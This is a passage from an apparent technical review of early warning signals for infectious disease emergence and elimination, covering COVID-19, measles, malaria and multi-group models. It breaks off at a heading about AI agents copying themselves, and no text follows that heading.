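Dablander and colleagues used daily case reports from 27 European countries between March and October 2020. They estimated R for each day, then calculated ten statistics over the period from the lowest R after the first wave to the highest R after it passed 1. They removed the trend with a four-day moving average, used a 15-day window for most of the statistics, and compared each statistic's Kendall's τ with those from 500 artificial series with no trend.

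In theory, every statistic except the coefficient of variation should have risen. But across the 270 combinations of country and statistic, there were only 22 significant rises and 61 significant falls. No country had more than three significant rises, and 11 had none. Other window lengths gave similar results. The test was generous because the period continued past the crossing, so a late signal could still count.

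The signals fail partly because R rises faster than disturbances fade. Across countries, the median lowest R was 0.77 and the median highest was 1.28, with 42 days between the two. If R rose steadily at that pace, it would go from 0.77 to 1 in only 19 days. But at an R of 0.77, a disturbance takes at least 43 days to shrink to 37% of its size if people are infectious for ten days on average.

The signals also failed because cases were still falling from the first wave, itself an enormous disturbance, when R began to rise again. Large counts fluctuate more than small ones, so the variance fell along with the cases.

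Dablander and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulated population of one million. They lowered R from 3 to 0.5 over 25 days, held it there and then let it climb back to 1. When they held it for 200 days, variance and autocorrelation rose before the second wave, as theory predicts. After a hold of only 50 days, both fell at first, whether or not a second wave followed. With their settings, infections halve about every 18 days while R is 0.5, so the number of infections would fall to about 15% of its starting level after 50 days and about 0.05% after 200 days.

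Some statistics had excellent AUCs even in the simulations most like the real pandemic. The mean fell whether or not a second wave followed, but it fell less before a second wave, so comparing the two sets of simulations could distinguish them. A health agency has only one history and can't make this comparison. The standard test is for a rising statistic, and under these conditions it detected almost none of the simulated second waves. A falling statistic wouldn't work as an alarm either, because it also falls when no second wave follows.

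### Studies with better results

In *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022) examined whether the signals work when the theory's conditions are met. They divided ten countries and regions by how slowly R had risen and how closely the fluctuations in cases followed a bell curve. Austria, Luxembourg, Singapore, South Korea, Veneto in Italy and the Australian state of Victoria met these conditions better than Denmark, Israel, Japan and Nepal.

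In the better-fitting group, the AUC for variance was 0.67 or 0.71, depending on the detrending method. In the other group it was 0.20 or 0.09, so variance usually fell. The AUC for autocorrelation was close to chance even in the better-fitting group. The longest lead time was five days, in Luxembourg, which was running more than 70,000 tests a week in a population of about 600,000.

These results support the idea that speed matters, but the two groups also differed in the kind of noise in their data. The test was fairly easy too, because Proverbio and colleagues compared the weeks around each crossing with earlier weeks in the same place, when the first wave was fading and variance would naturally fall. They made no comparison with places where R stayed below 1.

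O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, looked at 24 countries up to June 2021. They combined variance, autocorrelation and skewness into one score and raised an alarm when it stayed more than two standard deviations above its running average for two days. After each wave subsided, they discarded the old data and started again. On average, the alarm came 14.6 days before the first wave and 13.2 days before the second, but five days after the third had begun. In the United Kingdom, there was no alarm for the first wave, one 48 days before the second and one ten days after the third had begun.

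O'Brien and Clements blame the poor third result on the short gap between waves, which was only one or two weeks in countries such as Argentina and India. This agrees with Dablander and colleagues' explanation. The early alarms for the first wave need a different explanation, because R was already above 1 when the virus arrived. O'Brien and Clements suggest that the score can also respond to early exponential growth. Such an alarm may be useful, but it isn't a warning that R is approaching the threshold.

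The highest success rate comes from *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, in which variance gave a signal before the Christmas 2020 peak in 271 of 315 local areas in England. At a peak, however, R falls through 1 from above while many people are infected, so the conditions are almost the opposite of emergence. In the paper's simulations of emergence, R climbed from 0.5 to 1 in about two weeks, while people were infectious for ten days on average. Only 15% of these simulations gave a signal before the threshold, and the paper suggests that even these signals resulted from the low number of infections. In simulations of a sudden drop in transmission, variance gave a signal only after the drop.

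### Do different definitions explain the conflict?

The studies warn of different events, which explains much of the disagreement. *Forecasting the COVID-19 transmission in Italy based on the minimum spanning tree* is an extreme example. It claims a 15-day warning of the first Italian wave, but it defines the outbreak point as the peak in daily cases. Its signal came on 6 March 2020, three days before the prime minister announced a national lockdown.

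| Study | What the signal had to precede or accompany | Value of R at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Dablander and colleagues | The whole rise in R from its lowest to its highest value | From below 1 to above 1 |
| Proverbio and colleagues | The first day on which R was almost certainly above 1 | Above 1 |
| O'Brien and Clements | A statistically clear increase in cases | Above 1 |
| *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals* | The peak of a wave | Falling through 1 |
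| *Forecasting the COVID-19 transmission in Italy based on the minimum spanning tree* | The peak in daily cases, for the first wave | Falling through 1 |

When R is only slightly above 1, cases grow slowly, so an alarm can come weeks before a visible increase but after R has already passed 1. This could be true of the British alarm that came 48 days early. Luxembourg's five-day lead has a similar problem, because Proverbio and colleagues dated the crossing to when it was nearly certain that R was above 1, and by then it had probably been above 1 for some days.

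The results depend on the choice of period as well as on definitions. In Luxembourg and Austria, Proverbio and colleagues saw variance rise shortly before the crossing, whereas Dablander and colleagues found more falling statistics than rising ones. Both findings could be true if variance fell for weeks and then rose briefly. The readings 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, for example, have a τ of −0.64 overall, but the last three have a τ of 1. The two studies also used different data, since Proverbio and colleagues estimated the number of people currently infected and Dablander and colleagues used new cases. O'Brien and Clements avoided much of the decline from the first wave by restarting their analysis after that wave had subsided.

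The COVID-19 studies provide little evidence that the signals appeared before R reached 1. They also can't show how often the signals would give false alarms, because almost every European country had a second wave.

### Warning time in a faster system

Few experiments have measured how warning time depends on the speed of change. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (Pavithran and Sujith, 2021) describes one that used a metre-long air duct containing a heated wire mesh. Above a heating power of about 600 watts, the quiet state becomes unstable and the air pressure starts to oscillate strongly. Pavithran and Sujith raised the heating voltage at different speeds and measured the time between an alarm and the start of the oscillations.

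The warning time was proportional to the speed raised to the power −0.76 when the alarm came from autocorrelation. For the Hurst exponent, another measure of how strongly a series depends on its past, the power was −0.84. Doubling the speed therefore cut the warning time by about 41% for autocorrelation and 44% for the Hurst exponent, and a tenfold increase left about 17% and 14% of it.

These exponents should not be applied to epidemics, because the duct crosses a different kind of bifurcation and its sensor took 10,000 readings a second. Autocorrelation also gave much earlier warnings than variance, unlike in the COVID-19 studies. But when the voltage rose quickly, the visible change came well after the threshold, as in epidemics. In one fast run, the oscillations began about 470 watts past the threshold. An alarm could therefore come before the oscillations but after the threshold.

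### Can the delay be shortened?

More frequent reports help only to a limited extent, because counts from neighbouring days reflect many of the same chains of infection. In Europe's second wave, the period before R crossed 1 lasted about 19 days, less than half the recovery time, so even hourly counts would have covered less than half of one typical fluctuation.

Shorter windows reduce the delay caused by old data but add noise. In the English data, seven-day windows gave earlier and more frequent signals than windows of 10 to 30 days. Proverbio and colleagues also found slightly longer lead times with shorter windows, but they chose 14 days because very short windows make autocorrelation too noisy.

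Another option is to compare many places on the same day, which avoids mixing old and new values of R. *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals* calculated the variance across local areas within each of England's seven health regions. This variance gave a signal before every main peak the paper examined, and the signal for the mid-2021 wave came before or only slightly after the wave started. Comparing places cannot remove the lag in the infections themselves.

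Dablander and colleagues suggest that estimating R directly may take about as little effort as using these signals and be more reliable. Suppose successive generations contain 1,000, 800, 680 and 612 cases. Dividing each number by the one before gives an R of 0.80, then 0.85, then 0.90. If that trend continues, R will reach 1 in two more generations, even though cases have fallen throughout. Unlike variance, this estimate doesn't require the number infected to have settled.

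Estimating R from real data is harder because generations of infection overlap. Counting imported cases as local ones makes the estimate too high. Changes in testing can also bias the estimate, which always lags by the time between infection and report. An R above 1 doesn't guarantee another wave either, because R can hover there or fall again, as it did in several European countries. Dablander and colleagues would therefore prefer to estimate the probability of an outbreak, using other data as well, such as people's movements.

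Direct estimates work best when there are many cases. With 680 cases in the previous generation, the standard error of an R of 0.90 is about 0.04, assuming Poisson transmission. With only ten cases it is 0.3, so the estimate could not reliably distinguish 0.9 from 0.5. An agency with so few cases would have to combine many generations to estimate R, which again works only if R changes slowly.

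## Do the signals also show that a disease is nearing elimination?

A disease can also approach the epidemic threshold from above, as vaccination or other control measures make it harder to transmit. Recovery from disturbances slows on this side too, but the fall in the number of infected people changes which statistics are useful. The coefficient of variation, which stays flat before emergence, becomes one of the main signals of elimination.

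### Which reproduction number falls to 1?

An established infection already has an effective R of about 1, because if each case caused more than one new case on average, infections would increase until too few susceptible people were left for that to continue. Control measures lower a different number, the control reproduction number (Rc), which is the average number of new cases one case would cause if nobody were immune from past infection. For an infection with an R0 of 17, vaccinating half of all newborns eventually lowers Rc to 8.5. The infection can persist while Rc is above 1, so the threshold for elimination is Rc = 1.

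Estimating R directly from case counts can't measure how close a disease is to elimination, because the estimate would be about 1 whether Rc was 8 or 1.2. During COVID-19, though, this method looked like a good alternative to warning signals.

### Fluctuations when many people are infected

In the SIS model, where recovery gives no immunity, the infected share of a population of N people settles at 1 − 1/Rc. Disturbances shrink at rate (Rc − 1)γ. The balance between new disturbances and fading ones, used earlier for the birth-death-immigration process, gives

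variance = mean/(Rc − 1) = N/Rc.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

coefficient of variation = √(Rc/N)/(Rc − 1).

The table applies these formulas to 50,000 people and an infection that lasts ten years, ignoring imported cases.

| Statistic of the number infected | Rc = 10 | Rc = 2 | Rc = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45,000 | 25,000 | 4,500 |
| Variance | 5,000 | 25,000 | 45,000 |
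| Coefficient of variation | 0.16% | 0.63% | 4.7% |
| Autocorrelation at one year | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

As Rc falls from 2 to 1.1, the system takes ten times longer to recover from a disturbance, but the variance less than doubles. With fewer people infected, fewer chance infections and recoveries disturb the system. The coefficient of variation rises much faster because its denominator, the mean number of people infected, is shrinking.

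The theory of small fluctuations fits better here than below the threshold. At Rc = 1.1 the mean is still 21 standard deviations above zero, so a bell curve describes the fluctuations well. In the earlier examples below the threshold, the standard deviation was about as large as the mean.

The result is different in the SIR model, where people who recover stay immune. The same approximation gives a variance of about (N/R0)(1 − 1/Rc), which falls as Rc approaches 1. O'Regan and Drake's explanation is that such infections tend to follow cycles, which are kept going by chance events, and vaccination makes these cycles smaller. The coefficient of variation still rises, because the mean falls faster than the standard deviation. With five million people and measles-like settings, it rises from about 9% without vaccination to over 100% at Rc = 2. The approximation assumes small fluctuations, so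 by then it is only a rough guide.

### Why elimination looked easier to detect

O'Regan and Drake (2013) tested these predictions by running 500 simulations of each model approaching elimination and another 500 approaching emergence. They measured trends with Kendall's τ and compared them with the trends in simulations where vaccination stayed constant. In the SIS model, variance, autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation all rose before elimination, with AUCs close to 1. In the SIR model, autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation also worked well. Variance fell, as predicted, but was a much poorer indicator, especially when vaccination increased quickly. Before emergence, the AUCs were only just above 0.5 in both models.

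Part of this difference is real, because statistics are less noisy when thousands of people are infected. But the two tests also differed greatly in length. Vaccination rose so slowly in the main elimination simulations that they took 450 to 470 years to reach the threshold, while the emergence simulations took 30 years in the SIS model and ten in the SIR model.

The SIS emergence simulations covered only 30 years, which is short for an infection that lasts ten years. By the comparison of timescales in the previous section, fluctuations in those simulations could keep up with changes in R for only about the first eight years. In the elimination simulations, they could keep up for all but the last 22 of 450 years.

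In the SIR emergence test, R had also barely risen when vaccine coverage of newborns fell past the critical level, after about ten years. The model's equations imply a rise of only about 0.03, to no more than 0.71, because unvaccinated children take decades to change the susceptible share of a whole population. The statistics could hardly have shown a strong trend, so an AUC near 0.5 in this test does not show that the signals fail when R approaches 1 from below.

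### New cases can show the opposite trend

Elimination programmes usually count new cases, and the variance of new cases may not change in the same way as the variance of prevalence. Southall, Tildesley and Dyson model the number of new cases in a short period as a Poisson variable, so its variance falls with its mean as elimination approaches.

One test used an SIS model with 10,000 people, an infection that lasts five days and an Rc that fell from 5 to 1 in 400 days. Shortly before Rc reached 1, the AUC for variance was near 1 with prevalence data and near 0 with daily new cases. Both values mean that variance almost perfectly separated these simulations from ones with a constant Rc, but it rose in the prevalence data and fell in the new cases. An analyst who expected variance to rise would misread the data on new cases.

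The coefficient of variation rose before elimination in both kinds of data and separated the simulations almost perfectly. For a Poisson count, however, neither the coefficient of variation nor the variance provides any information beyond the fall in cases.

The length of the reporting period also matters. Southall, Tildesley and Dyson found that the Poisson approximation works well for periods of up to three days. If Rc falls slowly from 5 to 1.1 in their SIS model, then by the formulas for small fluctuations, the variance of daily counts drops from about 1,400 to 510, but the variance of weekly totals rises from about 7,700 to 16,600. Over a week, slow rises and falls in the number infected add more to the variance than the chance timing of individual infections. Variance is therefore likely to fall only if the reporting period is short compared with how long an infection lasts, or if the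 variance of prevalence is also falling.

The table summarises what to expect when conditions change slowly and reporting is constant. It draws on the formulas above and on the 2021 review by Southall and colleagues.

| Statistic | Emergence, prevalence | Emergence, incidence | Elimination, prevalence | Elimination, incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Rises | Rises | Rises in the SIS model, falls in the SIR model | Falls if reporting periods are short |
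| Coefficient of variation | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | Rises | Rises |
| Autocorrelation | Rises | Rises, but from a lower level | Rises, but can dip just before the threshold in the SIR model | Rises, but less clearly |

*Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing* notes that variance and the coefficient of variation were also the best predictors in models of the elimination of insect-borne diseases.

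Southall, Tildesley and Dyson tried to recover a rising variance from counts of new cases. They averaged daily counts over 30 days to estimate the rate of infection, then calculated the variance of the estimate. This variance rose before the threshold under both social distancing and vaccination. Under vaccination, however, the variance of the true rate mostly declined and rose only slightly near the end, so the clear rise calculated from the smoothed counts did not accurately reflect how the true variance changed.

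### Estimating the date of the crossing

In the SIS formula, the coefficient of variation grows without limit as Rc approaches 1. A curve fitted to its rise might therefore show when Rc will cross 1, as well as that it is getting closer.

Drake and Hay (2017), in *Monitoring the Path to the Elimination of Infectious Diseases*, looked for these signals in simulated smallpox in a population of 100,000. Vaccination of newborns began in year 350 and coverage climbed towards 96%, passing the critical level in year 381. They added up cases by year, removed the trend and calculated the coefficient of variation in a moving window of 30 yearly counts. The coefficient was steady before the campaign, rose as the threshold approached, fluctuated erratically after the crossing and declined as the last infections disappeared.

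They then fitted the hyperbola

w = a/(t − c) + b,

where w is the coefficient of variation in year t, b is its baseline, a sets how fast it grows and c is the estimated year of the crossing. Across 1,000 simulations, the estimates were slightly early on average, with a bias below 1%. If that percentage refers to the year number, 381, it allows an average error of almost four years in a campaign that took 31 years to reach the threshold.

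Reporting only 5% of cases made almost no difference. Under-reporting shrinks the standard deviation and the mean in the same proportion, so their ratio, the coefficient of variation, barely changes as long as enough cases remain. For example, if true cases average 1,000 a year with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, and an agency records a random 5% of them, the measured value is 0.52. If the average is only 20 true cases a year, the measured value is 1.1, and most of it comes from chance in reporting. The coefficient of variation is therefore robust to under-reporting while cases are common, but not in the last years of a campaign.

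A real programme would have trouble applying the method, because Drake and Hay fitted each curve to data up to the point where the signal reached 75% of its maximum, and nobody knows the maximum in advance. Every simulation crossed the threshold, and Southall and colleagues point out that the method's false alarm rate is unknown because no test had included programmes that fail to reach elimination.

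### Measles in Niger

A more realistic test reversed the earlier ranking. In *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022) fitted a measles model to weekly case reports from four cities in Niger between 1995 and 2005. The model included seasonal transmission, imported cases and under-reporting. They then simulated new data from the fitted model, so they knew when each threshold was crossed.

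To simulate re-emergence, they began with few susceptible people, as after a large outbreak, and let births replenish the susceptible group until R reached 1. They compared the second half of that period with the first. To simulate elimination, they raised vaccination steadily from 70% and compared the years before coverage reached the critical level with an equally long period before the increase began. They ran 500 simulations for each combination of settings.

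| Statistics | Re-emergence | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance, autocovariance | Rose, with AUCs often near 1 | Fell, with AUCs below 0.5, and reliable |
| Autocorrelation, index of dispersion | Rose, with AUCs often near 1 | Unreliable |
| Coefficient of variation, skewness, kurtosis | Poor | Unreliable |

The coefficient of variation, on which Drake and Hay's method depends, was not reliable here. Tredennick and colleagues suggest that strong seasons, cycles and local extinctions make measles in these cities too complicated for the simple theory of elimination. The three statistics that worked before elimination all fell, so they may have shown little more than a decline in cases. Performance was worse in small cities and when vaccination rose quickly.

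The signals detected re-emergence best when an outbreak had used up most of the susceptible people, because R then took longer to recover. At the mildest depletion tested, which left half of the estimated starting number of susceptible people, the AUCs were low for most cities. In Tredennick and colleagues' simulations, all outbreaks in Niamey, the capital, depleted the susceptible group at least that much, but only 26% did in Zinder, 21% in Maradi and 0.9% in Agadez.

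### Why cases continue after the crossing

An infection can keep spreading after R falls below 1. If 1,000 people are infected and R is 0.9, about 9,000 more catch the infection on average before it dies out. At R = 0.5, about 1,000 more do. In O'Regan and Drake's SIS simulations, where each infection lasts ten years, the number infected was still elevated 50 years after R fell below 1.

R is also likely to stay close to 1 at first, which makes the tail longer. When a programme vaccinates newborns, the susceptible share of the population declines only as one generation replaces another.

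Control has to continue until the last cases are gone, because even a few can restart transmission. Suppose a drug programme has reduced an infection to five people. If the programme stopped and R returned to 2, each case would have a one in two chance of starting a chain that dies out, according to the simplest random models. The chance that all five chains would die out is about 3%.

Drake and Hay want programmes to know whether they have crossed the threshold because the right response depends on it. Before the crossing, a programme may need extra effort, such as a supplementary vaccination campaign, while afterwards it only needs to keep up its current work. Neither answer justifies cutting back while cases remain. The signal's practical value may lie in persuading funders to keep paying when each year of work prevents fewer cases than the last.

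### The cost of a false alarm

For elimination, a false alarm is a worse error than a missed signal, while the reverse is true for emergence. A programme that misses the signal of elimination spends money on control for longer than necessary, but a false alarm may lead it to stop too early and lose years of progress. Southall and colleagues therefore prioritise specificity for elimination. Southall, Tildesley and Dyson cite the Global Malaria Eradication Program as an example of the harm that stopping early can do. The program began in 1955 and ended in 1969 because of funding shortages and drug resistance, and malaria then returned to parts of Europe.

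A programme that has cut cases sharply and then stalled above the threshold is the most likely source of a false alarm. Its mean case count has fallen, and the variance of its new cases may have fallen too. In the simulations by Gama Dessavre and colleagues described earlier, the coefficient of variation could distinguish such a programme from a successful one, but variance could not. Those simulations used prevalence, which few programmes measure. Brett and Rohani's detector is not a substitute, because they trained it only on emergence. Southall and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that its weights would suit elimination, and in 2021 they described a combined signal for elimination as an open problem.

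### What can yearly counts support?

Neglected tropical diseases are obvious candidates for such a signal, because many of them have official elimination targets. Gama Dessavre and colleagues say that every elimination programme has to decide when it can relax control. But the World Health Organization reports data on these diseases by year. Southall and colleagues note that detailed local data on sleeping sickness go back only to 2000, and they consider it unclear whether such short series can support early warning signals.

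A record that runs from 2000 to 2025 has 26 yearly counts, too few to fill one of Drake and Hay's 30-year windows. Ten-year windows would give 17 estimates of the coefficient of variation, but at most two of those windows would have no years in common. Even if the counts were independent and normally distributed, each estimate would have a standard error of roughly a quarter of its value. A doubling of the coefficient of variation might be visible, but a rise of 20 or 30% would not. Yearly counts can show a decline, but a single series this short is weak evidence about how close Rc is to 1.

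Local records could supply some of the missing data if researchers use spatial detrending or compare health districts in the same year. Tredennick and colleagues also suggest combining small populations, because chance affects each one strongly. Near elimination, however, districts may differ too much for these methods to work, because the last cases often occur in places that control measures have not reached.

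## Do the signals survive when hosts differ and the system has many parts?

The formulas so far describe a population as one well-mixed group with a single R. Real populations contain children and adults, towns and villages, and sometimes a second host such as a mosquito. Such a system has several recovery rates, and only one of them falls to zero at the epidemic threshold. The signals still appear, but their strength depends on where in the system an agency counts infections. These differences between groups are separate from superspreading within a group, which the dispersion parameter k describes.

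### Two groups with one threshold

Suppose that infected adults and children cause these average numbers of new cases:

| | Caused by one infected adult | Caused by one infected child |
|---|---|---|
| New adult cases | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New child cases | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Epidemiologists call this table the next-generation matrix. If 100 adults are infected at first, the next three generations contain 80, 70 and 63 cases. The ratio between generations settles at 0.9, with two adults for every child. This long-run ratio is the overall R, and it equals the matrix's dominant (largest) eigenvalue. An eigenvalue λ is the factor by which a particular mix of cases is multiplied in each generation. Here the eigenvalues solve

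λ² − (0.6 + 0.5)λ + (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2) = 0,

which gives 0.9 and 0.2.

R would be 0.6 if the infection spread only among adults and 0.5 if it spread only among children. If every number in the matrix rises by a ninth, the overall R reaches 1, but the within-group values reach only 0.67 and 0.56. An agency that studied each group separately and treated infections from the other group as introductions would wrongly conclude that both were far from the threshold.

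If infections last a week on average in both groups, disturbances fade at rates of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 a week. A disturbance that adds two adult cases for every child case fades at the slow rate and takes ten weeks to shrink to 37% of its original size. One that adds three adult cases for every two child cases it removes fades at the fast rate and shrinks that much in just over a week. At the threshold, the slow rate reaches zero, while the fast rate is still 0.78 a week.

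### A group that gives almost no warning

Now suppose that a town and a village each have one introduction a week, and that a case in either place causes an average of 0.02 cases in the other. Infections again last a week. R within the village stays at 0.3, while R within the town rises. The table gives the results when the birth-death-immigration process is extended to both places.

| Statistic of the number infected | Overall R = 0.5 | Overall R = 0.9 | Overall R = 0.99 |
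|---|---|---|---|
| Town: mean | 2.1 | 10 | 109 |
| Town: index of dispersion | 2.0 | 10 | 106 |
| Town: weekly autocorrelation | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Village: mean | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Village: index of dispersion | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Village: weekly autocorrelation | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

The village's signals hardly change as R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because the village has only about 3% of the cases in the slowly fading pattern. Its signals rise by R = 0.99, but by then R has covered 98% of the distance from 0.5 to the threshold. Combining the two places' counts would work much better than watching the village alone, because the combined counts have an index of dispersion of 9.3 at R = 0.9.

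### Five simulated populations

*Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* tested whether the signals appear in detailed simulations as well as in simple equations. It used five models of a measles-like infection in about a million people. Two models assumed a well-mixed population, one with school terms and one without. The third divided people into 75 age groups and used contact data from a British survey. The fourth was a network of household, school and community contacts based on Italian data. The fifth, an agent-based simulator called FRED, tracked individual residents of a simulated Pittsburgh area at home, school and work.

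R0 was about 10 in every model, and vaccine uptake fell from 92% to 70% over 15 years, past a threshold near 90%. The study ran each model 100 times with complete reporting. It estimated when R reached 1 by fitting a simpler transmission model to the cases. For the one model where this time was known exactly, the estimate was 15.6 years and the true value was 15.3. The last column of the table below comes from the fitted curves.

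| Model | R at the start | Years until R = 1 | R one year before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed, no seasons | 0.79 | 15.6 | 0.97 |
| Well mixed, school terms | 0.78 | 14.2 | 0.97 |
| Age groups | 0.75 | 12.3 | 0.96 |
| Contact network | 0.81 | 13.6 | 0.97 |
| FRED | 0.89 | 9.6 | 0.98 |

Autocorrelation at a lag of one month rose before the threshold in all five models, which is good evidence that critical slowing down does not depend on simple equations. The autocorrelation never reached 1, partly because infections reduced the number of susceptible people and partly because R rose too quickly.

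The study measured performance by comparing readings during the decline in uptake with readings from the five years before it. The AUC was 0.5 at first and rose gradually. One year before the crossing, it was 0.75 to 0.83 for the mean and variance and 0.67 to 0.81 for the autocorrelation and index of dispersion. The coefficient of variation, skewness and kurtosis rose in some models and fell in others.

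These scores are modest given that R was already at least 0.96. The test was also fairly easy, since vaccine uptake was constant in the comparison period and reporting never changed. Vaccination records would have given a much earlier warning, because uptake fell below 90% after about 16 months, at least eight years before R reached 1 in any of the models.

In all the models, every newborn had the same chance of vaccination, so none included communities that refuse vaccines. Research on such clusters is needed, according to the study. A small community like this could account for most of the slowly fading pattern but few of the national cases. If so, the signal would be hard to see in national counts, much as it was in the village's counts.

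### Which variable slows down?

The number of susceptible people also fluctuates, and these fluctuations can be slow for reasons unrelated to the threshold. Drake and colleagues show that below the threshold, the SIR model has one recovery rate for the number infected and a second equal to μ, the death rate of the hosts. If μ is 0.02 a year, a surplus of susceptible people takes 50 years to shrink to 37% of its original size. The autocorrelation of the number susceptible from one year to the next is about 0.98 whether R is 0.1 or 0.9. An analyst could mistake this high autocorrelation for critical slowing down, but it comes from slow births and deaths.

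If infections last 22 days, host turnover is the slowest process until R passes about 0.999. O'Dea and colleagues therefore distinguish the slowest rate from the rate that reaches zero at the threshold, which they call the informative eigenvalue. A method that measures only the slowest rate will usually miss the informative eigenvalue.

O'Dea and colleagues tested this by simulating 20 years of weekly data for ten million people. They estimated the distance to the threshold from how quickly autocorrelation faded as the lag increased. Estimates from the number of people infected were generally accurate on both sides of the threshold, but those from the number susceptible were unreliable below it. Estimates from case reports could be as accurate as those from the number infected, but case reports more often contained too little information for any estimate, especially when many cases went unreported.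 The researchers recommend a record much longer than the time a disturbance takes to fade, with intervals between observations much shorter than that time.

The best variable to monitor also depends on the statistic. Before elimination, the variance of the number infected falls in the SIR model, but Drake and colleagues found that the variance of the number susceptible peaks near the threshold. When vaccination declines and the disease approaches re-emergence, both variances rise. These results concern fluctuations, so they are not a reason to avoid estimating the overall size of the susceptible group, which directly affects R.

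Morr, Boers and Ashwin (2023) show in *Internal noise interference in anticipation of tipping points* that random disturbances elsewhere in the system may also interfere with indicators of slowing down, even when only one direction loses stability. They show this for folds, not for epidemic thresholds.

### Mosquitoes and people

Malaria is an extreme two-group system, because people and mosquitoes infect each other but neither infects its own kind. *Leading indicators of mosquito-borne disease elimination* (O'Regan, Lillie and Drake, 2015) simulated malaria in 1,000 people and 10,000 mosquitoes. At the starting values, an infected person would infect 150 mosquitoes if all were susceptible, and each of those would infect 1.5 people. One human case would therefore lead to 150 × 1.5 = 225 others, which is how the model defines R0. The dominant eigenvalue of the matrix is √225 = 15, because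 it measures growth over one step, from one species to the other, and a full cycle takes two steps. Both numbers equal 1 at the epidemic threshold, even though R within each group is always zero.

Case numbers are a poor guide to progress in this model. By its formulas, cutting mosquito bites by 87% lowers R0 from 225 to 4, but the share of people infected falls only from 99% to 71%. Most of the decline comes near the end of the campaign, so a signal that responded earlier would be valuable.

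O'Regan and colleagues simulated four control measures 500 times each, with R0 taking between 6 and 27 years to reach 1. When bed nets reduced bites or other measures reduced the number of mosquitoes, the variance, coefficient of variation and autocorrelation all distinguished these simulations almost perfectly from ones without added control. When drugs shortened human infections or insecticides shortened mosquitoes' lives, variance and the coefficient of variation still worked well, but autocorrelation was less accurate. Whether variance rose or fell also depended on the measure. Variance fell when drugs shortened infections, for example, so an agency would need to know which measure caused the change. The coefficient of variation was the least affected by under-reporting.

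O'Regan and colleagues suggest that autocorrelation did worse because shortening infections or mosquitoes' lives can raise one recovery rate while the other falls. Their settings may exaggerate the problem. With an R0 of 225, drugs alone reach the threshold only when a human infection lasts about 11 hours, and insecticides alone only when a mosquito lives for about an hour. Weekly observations are too infrequent to capture such rapid events. Harris and colleagues saw autocorrelation rise in Kericho, but before a resurgence rather than elimination.

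### Stronger signals without an approaching threshold

Differences between groups can also produce a false signal. Suppose that R is 0.5 among care workers and 0.5 among the residents they look after, with one introduction a week in each group. Workers also infect residents, but residents never infect workers. The overall R is then 0.5 however many residents each worker infects, because infections never return to the workers. The signals among residents nevertheless get stronger, as the birth-death-immigration process shows for infections that last a week:

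| Residents infected by each infected worker | Overall R | Index of dispersion, residents | Weekly autocorrelation, residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.79 |

An analyst who applied the one-group formulas to the last row would estimate R at about 0.8. So even when both statistics rise together, they can mislead, because outbreaks among workers act like clustered introductions for the residents.

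Mathematicians call such a system non-normal. Its patterns of disturbance overlap, so their sum can grow for a while even though each pattern fades. The matrix J gives the rates at which a disturbance in each group changes the disturbances in both groups. If the largest eigenvalue of the average of J and its transpose (J with rows and columns exchanged) is positive, some disturbances grow at first. In the last row of the table, that eigenvalue is 0.5 per week, although every disturbance eventually fades.

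*Illusions of Criticality* presents this mechanism as a general source of false alarms and shows that variance and autocorrelation can rise while all recovery rates stay the same, most clearly when the asymmetry changes over time. It also argues that every system with more than one variable goes through such a phase before a real bifurcation, which can make the threshold look closer than it is. Its real-world evidence comes from recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures, not from epidemics.

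Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026), in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions*, apply the idea to the SIR model. They followed fluctuations through an epidemic wave with R0 fixed at 4, so the wave rose and fell without any bifurcation. The variance of the number infected peaked twice. The first peak came mainly from disturbances that grew and then stopped growing as susceptible people ran out, much as in ordinary critical slowing down. The second came when disturbances should have been fading, because the directions in which they fade had rotated towards the number infected, which shifted existing variation into that number.

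Simulations broadly agreed with these predictions in populations of 10,000 and 100,000. In a population of 1,000, epidemics took off at different times and the second peak disappeared.

The result weakens the signals as evidence that R is nearing 1, but they could also help predict when waves will peak or reach a low point. However, Looker and colleagues measured each day's variance across many simulated epidemics, and a real region has only one epidemic at a time. They note that averaging over time is not a valid substitute while conditions are changing, although records from similar places might help.

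While an infection is below the threshold, interaction between susceptible and infected people should cause few false signals. A surplus of susceptible people adds cases in proportion to the number already infected, which is close to zero before emergence. The care-home problem can still occur when there are few cases, because it arises from one-way transmission between groups.

### Comparing neighbouring places

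When groups are linked, the correlation between their numbers of infected can provide a signal. Suppose that in two identical towns, each case causes an average of *a* cases in its own town and *b* in the other. The overall *R* is *a* + *b*, and in the birth-death-immigration process the correlation between the numbers infected in the two towns is *b*/(1 − *a*). If *b* is 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.17 at *R* = 0.5 to 0.50 at *R* = 0.9 and approaches 1 at the threshold, because longer chains have more chances to reach both towns. An agency with many such pairs could estimate the correlation from a single week's data. The correlation would also rise if travellers began to bring the infection to both towns at once.

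Phillips, Anand and Bauch (2020), in *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points*, tested several spatial indicators in a simulated two-layer network, where a childhood infection spread through physical contacts and opinions about vaccination spread through social ties. Mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, was among the best indicators of approaching vaccine refusal and outbreaks. The simulation recorded every tie between people, but a health agency could usually only compare districts.

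## What has been observed of AI agents copying themselves or spreading?

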